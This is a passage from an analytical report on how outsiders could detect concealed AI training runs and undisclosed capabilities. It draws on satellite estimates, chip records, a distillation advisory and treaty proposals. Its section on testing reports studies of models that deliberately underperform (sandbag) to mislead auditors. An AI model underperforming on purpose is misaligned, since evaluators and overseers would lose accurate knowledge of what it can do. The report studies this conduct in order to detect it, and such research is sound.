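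The judgment therefore supports the Mission's fact-finding much more firmly than its reasoning about intent. The judges praised its methods, and the dissenters' main objection would have stood even if every fact had been proved. How well the judgment supports the reasoning about intent depends on which of the Mission's conclusions we consider. In 2018 the Mission said that the circumstances warranted an inference of genocidal intent, which a judge could accept and still vote with the dissent. In 2019 it ruled out every other reasonable conclusion. Nine judges eventually agreed, but they had heard Myanmar's defence and examined the alternatives at length. Six other judges heard the same case and still thought the aim could have been expulsion or punishment.

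## What outsiders can infer about concealed AI training

The Mission's satellite images showed that villages had burned, but not who burned them or why. Anyone investigating a secret AI training run would have much the same problem. A large data centre is easy to see from above, and analysts can estimate roughly how much computing it could do. It is much harder to tell whether the owner is training a new model or running finished ones for customers.

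To train a model, a developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts its internal settings after each batch. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Researchers and regulators usually measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 100 trillion trillion.

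### What a training run leaves behind

| Trace | What an outsider can observe | What it shows | What else looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, company accounts | The most computing an owner could do | Chips for serving users, or chips still in storage |
| Electricity | Utility records, substations, on-site power plants | The size of the load and how steady it is | Serving users, cryptocurrency mining, smelters, paper mills |
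| Cooling | Towers, chillers and fans in satellite images | Roughly how much power the computers can use | Serving users |
| Buildings | Construction work, permits, backup generators | Where and when new capacity appears | Warehouses, ordinary data centres |
| Staff | Job adverts, parked cars, whistleblowers | Sometimes the purpose of the work | Research on small models, product development |
| Spending | Company accounts, loans | The total budget for computing | Serving users, experiments |
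| Network traffic | Data entering and leaving a site | Whether many outside users depend on it | Scientific computing, large internal jobs |

The most important overlap is between training models and serving users. The research group Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same data centre to experiment on models, train them and deploy them. Chips are expensive, so an owner will try to keep them busy in either case. High heat output and power use are therefore about equally likely whether a data centre is training models or serving users, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.

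Electricity use is good evidence of a site's size. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts (MW). A utility would notice a customer that large, but that customer might be a cryptocurrency mine, and some mines in the United States use up to 500 MW. SatVu, a company that sells heat images, says its satellites can record industrial activity by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to DataCentreNews UK. Such images can show that a building is running, but not what its computers are calculating.

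Outsiders could in principle use network traffic to tell training from serving users. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, but mostly inside the site, where outsiders cannot see it. A site that serves users sends data over the public internet, and the amount tends to rise and fall with the time of day. A busy site with very little outside traffic would be more suspicious, although its owner could also be running experiments or processing a large batch of documents. An internet provider or intelligence agency might measure this traffic, but few independent researchers could.

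Staff are the only source in the table who might tell an investigator directly what a site is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) argues that methods that rely on people could still work if a developer spread its computing over many small sites, because the project would need many accomplices. An inside witness would be as valuable to an investigator of AI training as an officer from the Tatmadaw's headquarters would have been to the Mission.

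### Estimating the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, has a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. On behalf of Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate its capacity in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.

The analysts began with the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so the number, type and size of the cooling units on a building limit how much power its computers can draw. The site has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, but one zone has far fewer cooling towers, so the analysts concluded that it probably did not house powerful AI chips. They calculated that four buildings in the other two zones could supply 286 MW to their computers.

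In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI next looked for signs that the buildings were running. Water vapour hung above at least one cooling tower, and several fans had coloured "ghosts" in the images, which indicates they were turning. By August 2026 three of the four buildings appeared to be operating. Epoch AI also assumed that computers filled only 76 per cent of the available racks, the reported average for the surrounding district. This reduces the power estimate to about 216 MW for all four buildings and 170 MW for the three that appeared to be operating.

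The images cannot show which chips are inside. The analysts inferred this from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service about four months after they are sold. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so they put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

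The top of that interval is nearly four times the bottom, but it is still narrow enough to rule out, for example, that Horinger rivals Colossus 2. The interval does not show what Huawei uses the site for, and Huawei's documents describe servers designed both for training large models and for running them.

### From chips to total operations

An investigator can convert a site's capacity into the size of a possible training run:

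total operations = chips × peak operations per chip per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that they achieve in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. A common assumption for a large training run is 40 per cent.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that Huawei used all of Horinger's operating chips to train one model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. An H100 can perform at most 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that most leading developers use for training. So 81,000 H100-equivalents could perform at most about 1.6 × 10²⁰, and the whole run would come to:

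1.6 × 10²⁰ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁶

This is five times the Californian threshold. At the same rate, the site would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days.

The inputs are uncertain, however. The ranges for utilisation and days below are assumptions, and the range for chips is Epoch AI's.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 36,000 | 81,000 | 141,000 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
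| Days | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Total operations | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |

The highest total is about 13 times the lowest, but the three inputs are unlikely to be all at their highest or all at their lowest. If their errors are independent, a more realistic range is roughly 2 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. Training with 16-bit numbers instead would roughly halve these totals.

The table omits the share of the chips that worked on this one model, which is a much larger uncertainty than those it includes. If the share was a fifth, the central estimate falls to 10²⁶. If Huawei used the whole site to serve customers, it trained nothing there. The calculation therefore gives a ceiling on what Huawei could have trained at Horinger in that time, but doesn't show whether it trained anything.

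A ceiling can still be useful. If all of a country's sites were too small to reach an agreed limit, an investigator could be fairly confident that the country had not exceeded it, whatever its companies said. But this works only if the investigator has found nearly all the sites.

### How accurate the estimates are

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a data centre or how much power they use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The Federation was more optimistic. In case studies of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, it found differences between companies' announcements and what was visible on the ground, so images can at least catch some false claims about construction.

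Outsiders now seem able to estimate power more accurately than the pessimists expected. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, from which its model calculated 210.5 MW of cooling. The figure in Google's permit works out at about 212 MW. Where the comparison figure was less direct, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's result was between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure.

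These results probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because Epoch AI adjusted it using the same cases. The organisation estimates that 80 per cent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but larger errors do occur. Its analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and calculated a power figure of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

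Some data centres are also missing from the count. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. In November 2025 the figure was 15 per cent, according to 404 Media. Epoch AI discovers many sites through company announcements and news reports, so it is most likely to miss sites that nobody has mentioned in public, which are the most relevant to concealed training.

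Estimates of individual training runs are much less accurate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. He added that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were among the world's most capable at release. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic's remark that many used "considerably less" and notes that the totals include the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models could still have exceeded 10²⁶, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

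In March 2025, Anthropic had already told a writer that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a correction that Willison (2025) published.

Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let a developer get more from the same number of operations. Outsiders who inferred the amount of computing used to train a model from its abilities could therefore easily have overestimated it.

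Spending is also misleading. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 35 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, which would cost $70 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The quarter's budget could therefore have paid for about 140 such runs. Obviously Anthropic did not do this. It had users to serve, and AI companies put "a lot of total compute" into experiments to find the best training methods, as You told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

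These errors could lead to false accusations. Suppose an investigator had concluded from Claude's abilities that Anthropic must have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, and the company had reported no run that large. The investigator might have accused the company of concealing a run that never happened.

A company that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason to understate its training compute. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been recommending a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June, and that this might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This makes the low figures more credible, since Anthropic was not using them to escape scrutiny. However, the correction came from the company, and outsiders could not have got it from better satellite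 images.

Anthropic has also proposed that developers publish how they divide their computing power among uses. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give independent evaluators access to Anthropic's internal data. Such disclosures would supply the number missing from the Horinger calculation, but only for companies that cooperate.

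### The chance of finding a secret data centre

Whether outsiders can detect a data centre depends most on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of proposed methods for checking international AI agreements, concluded that outsiders can mostly detect data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide them. Detection becomes much harder below that size.

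This cut-off comes largely from one test that the researcher Joshua Clymer ran on a program that recognises data centres. The program identified every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to measure a detection rate. Even a program that finds half of all small sites would miss all four about 6 per cent of the time.

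Cooling offers a physical reason to expect a cut-off near this size, though. Large data centres often need cooling towers, which are unusual on small buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can fit into about 2,000 square metres, so a row of big towers beside it would look odd. But the country has almost six million commercial buildings, nearly all of them in the smaller group, so well over 100,000 small buildings have cooling towers. Analysts would need the number and size of the towers, or some other source, to shorten the list.

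Koopmanschap and Barten did not estimate the overall probability of detecting a deliberately hidden site. They thought that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. Intelligence agencies' capabilities are mostly secret, so public research may understate the chance of detection.

At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need almost five months to perform 10²⁶ operations but only about two weeks to perform 10²⁵. If Anthropic's figures are typical, a site near the limit of easy detection could train a model as large as many of the best ones of 2026. Better algorithms make detection harder because they reduce the size of the run that investigators have to find.

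Chip records provide a separate check. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expected further work to trace many of the untraced chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough limit on how large a hidden cluster could be, but it isn't evidence that one exists, because the missing chips may belong to thousands of small firms.

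Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal how they use it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know what China does with its computing power without better information, such as from customer identity checks.

Investigators can improve their chances by combining methods. Baker and colleagues suggest satellite and infrared images, records from the companies that supply data centres, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Suppose, for illustration, that images have a 60 per cent chance of revealing a hidden site, supplier records 50 per cent and whistleblowers 40 per cent. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

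1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.88

As with the Mission's witnesses, the sum exaggerates the benefit of combining sources if they depend on each other. For example, analysts who take satellite images only of places listed in supplier records will miss any site missing from those records.

Inspections would provide much better evidence of how an owner uses its chips, but they usually require the permission of the government concerned, which Myanmar never gave the Mission. An AI agreement could commit its parties in advance to allow inspections. Refusing one would then breach the agreement, even if the refusal did not show what was inside the facility.

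### The US accusation against six Chinese companies

Companies can also conceal what they train a model on. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a stronger "teacher" model and uses them to train its own "student" model. This is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

American suspicions go back to 2024, when Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. In spring 2026 the State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. TechRadar reported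 that China's embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations.

The dispute grew in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and US officials accused the company of distilling American models. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

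On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency published a joint advisory, which the NSA announced on its website. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the US government's most detailed public account of such distillation so far.

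The agencies alleged that the companies had used billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in millions of exchanges with American models, according to CyberScoop. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' AI strategy, "not merely a supplement". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also lists which American models each company targeted. For example, the advisory alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2 on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Caixin (2026).

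The agencies also accused China's government, saying that the companies had probably acted with its knowledge. The government objected the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

This accusation has an unusual advantage over satellite-based estimates, because requests to an American model pass through the American company's own servers, where the company can count and read them. The company must still show who was behind the accounts and what they did with the answers. A Chinese company might send many requests only to test a rival's model or to help its programmers write code. Millions of systematic questions are much more likely if someone is collecting training data, but the American company cannot prove from records of the questions alone that the answers were used to train a particular model.

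Outsiders also can't tell from the amount of data how important it was. Developers usually train a large model on trillions of tokens, so billions would be a small fraction. But they use much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples in the later stages of training, where good answers from a stronger model could make a large difference.

The agencies' argument about DeepSeek's computing power is weaker. According to Caixin, they alleged that DeepSeek's claim to have trained R1 with very little computing was false because the company had used distillation. But distillation would not make that claim false. In the alleged distillation, another company's chips produced the teacher model's answers, so DeepSeek could have reported its own chips' work accurately and still left out an important reason why it needed so little. That omission would mislead people about how DeepSeek built the model,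 but it would not conceal a training run.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) provided some independent support in November. It describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

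These papers are persuasive because the researchers were describing their own work, months or years before the advisory. They are hard to reconcile with the Ministry of Commerce's flat denial. But the projects were fairly small, and the researchers published openly. The papers make it much more believable that Chinese companies train on American models' answers, though they don't show that all six did so in secret or on an industrial scale.

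Chinese officials took a softer line in private talks in Chengdu in July. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

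A court could have tested the American evidence and let the accused companies answer it. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that US companies had preferred lobbying to lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Investigators cannot settle this from records of requests to American models. They would need to compare models trained with and without the American models' answers, and the developers are best placed to do that.

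## What outsiders can infer about undisclosed AI capabilities

An undisclosed capability is something an AI model can do that its developer has not reported. It is harder to detect than a training run, which occupies a large data centre for weeks. A finished model is a file of numbers, and its abilities have no physical form. Overhead images of a data centre do not show whether the model running there can break into computer networks.

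### Why a model's size is a poor guide to its ability

Outsiders can estimate a rough upper limit on the computing a developer used for training, but as algorithms improve, that figure becomes a less reliable guide to what the model can do. backslashN pointed out that this is a problem for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. One such proposal, Plan A, assumed that developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. If strong models need less computing, small unmonitored clusters may be big enough too.

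Developers train models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how well it does so, with lower being better. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Pretraining loss does not capture this second stage, as Kaplan notes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, so someone who knew only the loss would have thought them about equally capable.

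Even a released model may do more for its developer than for anyone else, because the developer can run many copies of it for longer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who put the difference in computing at roughly 10,000 times.

Capability also has no agreed unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale works like degrees Celsius, where each degree means the same amount of extra heat. Investigators will therefore do better to ask whether a model has a particular ability, such as finding flaws in a given kind of software, than how capable it is overall.

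### Ability, knowledge and intent to conceal

Whether a model has a capability, whether its developer knows about it, and whether the developer means to hide it are separate questions.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and give infinite speeds. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. OpenAI then set its own model to work on all the open ones. The model's agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started.

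The model could presumably already have solved the Navier–Stokes problem on 31 August. OpenAI knew of a "step change" in its performance but had not tried it on that problem, so the company did not know of this ability and could not have reported or hidden it.

A developer can also know more than it tells the public. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report estimating that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version, which Anthropic showed to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In that version Anthropic also put its central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

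The public statement was accurate as a best estimate but left out much of the doubt. The omission matters because Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The omission is still weak evidence of an intent to conceal, since a company with that intent would be unlikely to give the fuller version to an evaluator that publishes its findings.

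Testers can measure an AI system's abilities directly if the developer lets them, and internal test results would show what the developer knew. Only the question of whether the developer meant to hide an ability resembles the question of whether the Tatmadaw's commanders had genocidal intent, because both are about purpose. A developer may keep quiet because it is still checking a result or does not want to help competitors. A false statement to a regulator, or an instruction to staff to keep certain test results from evaluators, would be better evidence of concealment than silence.

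### What the published proofs revealed

Outsiders learned what OpenAI's model could do because the company chose to publish. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced many more results from the same model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reported 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results.

A published proof is excellent evidence of a model's minimum ability. Anyone can check the Navier–Stokes proof with Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs, so nobody has to trust OpenAI that it is correct. But the proof doesn't show everything the model can do, because a company can publish a model's mathematics without disclosing its skill at, for example, computer hacking.

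Successes alone also do not show how reliable a model is. OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family of results answers one problem, the model solved roughly 9 per cent of them:

372 / 4,000 ≈ 0.09

Without the figure of 4,000, an outsider could not have distinguished a model that solves nearly everything from one that fails ten times for each success. OpenAI also reported that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service, which suggests that using the ability took fairly little computation.

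A finished proof does not show how much help the model had. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that their work had influenced the company, according to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The dispute affects what outsiders can infer, since finding a method takes more ability than completing someone else's. But OpenAI said that nearly every paper in the October release came from a single prompt to a single agent. Borrowed ideas are also a poor explanation for hundreds of results.

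Rumours circulated before the September announcement, but they were unreliable. Buckmaster and Alpöge had shown that the related Euler equations can break down, which mathematicians regard as a step towards solving the Navier–Stokes problem. If the rumour OpenAI heard was about their work, it was an exaggeration, because it described this step as solutions to two Millennium Prize problems.

In September, an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models. Constantin reports that the group was worried about a "two-tier system" in which companies outrun the rest of the field. The concern is reasonable, but if companies complied, outsiders would lose one of the clearest public signs of what unreleased models can do. The group also asked companies to publish the prompts, time and computing used for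 each result, which would help outsiders infer more from the results.

### Trends, staff accounts and other indirect signs

When a company publishes nothing, outsiders can extrapolate from the models it has released. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Extending such a curve gives a sensible first guess about the next model.

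The method fails when there is a sudden jump, which is what an investigator would most want to find. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. Over nine months, the old trend predicts a fall of 0.017 and the new one 0.117. Outsiders could not have calculated these figures, because OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase.

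Scores from unreleased models can also change the trend that outsiders infer. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's public models alone were compatible with one jump and otherwise steady progress, but that the scores of its internal models ruled this out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, using the internal scores, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

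Heavy internal use of a model suggests that the people who know it best find it useful. Outsiders mostly see only the results, such as faster releases, which could also come from more chips or more staff. METR had internal data and could rule out faster growth in training compute, but its estimate that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration was still a guess, which it called substantially uncertain. Anthropic now publishes a measure of how much of its AI research is done by AI. Similar measures from other companies would help outsiders.

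Staff can describe models that outsiders have never used, but their impressions are an unreliable measure of ability. For a risk report in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed employees on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing response as negative.

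METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key area of research. This is a fair argument because Anthropic had released the model, so many outside users could have noticed such an ability. The argument would be nearly worthless for a model that only its developer can use.

Changes in hiring and security are even weaker signs. A company might stop recruiting programmers because its AI can do their work, or because it is short of money. It might tighten office security to protect a remarkable new model or an ordinary one that it fears rivals will steal. An investigator could reasonably use such changes to decide where to look, but they should barely alter an estimate of what a particular model can do.

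### Whether testers can detect a model that underperforms

Direct access avoids most of these problems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models between March and June 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). But a test understates a model's ability if the model underperforms on it, which researchers call sandbagging.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic studied how well auditors can detect models that deliberately underperform. In their paper, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, of which two underperformed on some tests and three were honest. Some models also had odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. A second team audited the models without knowing which were honest. The auditors spent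 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying prompts that might improve performance and looking for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models.

| Model | Actual behaviour | Auditors' confidence that it underperformed, before training | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
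| Oak | Underperformed on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors caught one of the two underperforming models and wrongly accused all three honest ones. They concluded that Cedar, the underperforming model they missed, was the only one they could confidently recommend for deployment. With training access, they again caught one of two and wrongly accused two of three. In both phases, an honest model was more likely to be accused than an underperforming one, so an accusation had a likelihood ratio below 1. Five models are far too few to establish general rates, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, and the first team was trying to fool the auditors.

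Training was much better at revealing ability than at identifying which models had hidden it. Training on a single correct example of a test question was enough to bring out the full performance of both underperforming models, although the auditors ran out of time to try this on the test where Oak underperformed. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, causing false alarms. These don't matter to an investigator who only wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score shows that whether or not the model was hiding its ability. The method may work less well on a model that underperforms for its own reasons.

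Other methods have had mixed results. Psychologists detect people who fake memory loss by giving them multiple-choice questions. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. A score of 10 would happen by luck less than once in a thousand attempts, which suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports a trial of this idea on small language models told to do badly. The models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so their scores did not show that they were underperforming deliberately. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) examines this pattern as a possible warning sign, but cautions that a more sophisticated model could imitate a normal pattern.

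Asking a model whether it is deliberately underperforming is also unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about this to five ordinary models. One falsely answered yes to six questions, another to three, and the other three models to none. Tools that read a model's internal activity do not yet solve the problem. Their results vary from model to model and carry over poorly to new kinds of deception, according to the survey of earlier work in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

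Evaluators can combine several kinds of evidence. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR describes using another AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and judges that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. Such answers are useful when a model may be deceiving its developer, but much less so when the developer may be deceiving the evaluator.

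Even clear proof that a model underperformed would not show what the developer intended. Taylor and colleagues note that faulty training can cause underperformance by accident, and that a model might someday underperform strategically. To show concealment, an investigator would need evidence that the developer arranged the low scores, or knew about the underperformance and reported the scores as genuine.

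### What a refusal to allow testing shows

A developer might refuse outside testing to hide a dangerous ability, but it also has ordinary reasons to refuse. Testers could leak methods that competitors would copy, and each additional person with access makes the model easier to steal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing the company's pretraining figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage, but another company could in good faith decide otherwise.

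Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of developers hiding a dangerous ability would refuse a test, and so would 60 per cent of the others. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If an investigator had put the chance of concealment at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, the refusal changes it only slightly:

1/9 × 1.5 = 1/6, or about 14 per cent

The terms of the offer can greatly change how informative a refusal is. If the testers agree to work on the company's premises, copy nothing and let it remove trade secrets from their report, a developer with nothing to hide has less reason to refuse. If only 15 per cent of such developers still refused, the ratio would be 6, and a refusal would raise the chance of concealment from 10 to 40 per cent. An investigator who wants a refusal to be informative should first offer terms that address the innocent reasons for refusing. The access that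 four leading companies gave METR suggests that such terms are practical.

Inferences from partial access need the same care. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, because the removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which competitors would value. Anthropic also let METR publish its main conclusions and say that there were redactions.

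Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. The dropped check is harder to interpret than the redactions because outsiders do not know what it would have found. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future, so evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to be lenient. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would make access less dependent on goodwill.

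Myanmar refused to let the UN Mission in, but the International Court of Justice, where Myanmar did defend itself, did not count non-cooperation as a sign of genocidal intent. An AI company's refusal to let outsiders test its model deserves similar caution. It does not show that the company knows what the model can do, because a developer that has never tested for a dangerous skill may turn testers away to avoid finding out.

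## Applying the mission's method to an AI training trigger

Several researchers have proposed international agreements with a training trigger, a threshold of computing power or capability above which the parties would have to halt training. No such agreement is in force. Under one, somebody would have to decide whether a country had secretly crossed the threshold. The Mission's method is an obvious model, because the Mission reached a serious finding without the accused government's cooperation. But an inspector of AI training would usually have fewer witnesses and would have to act before any harm occurred.

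### Who would decide that a trigger had been met

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent superintelligent AI until someone can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A technical body could pause such a run if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would oversee the technical body and act only by consensus.

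The draft asks for different evidence at different steps:

| Step | Evidence required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Asking another party for an explanation | A concern | Any party |
| Inspecting a suspected site | "Credible information" | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| Finding a violation, then calling for sanctions or taking chips away | Not specified | The Executive Council, by consensus |
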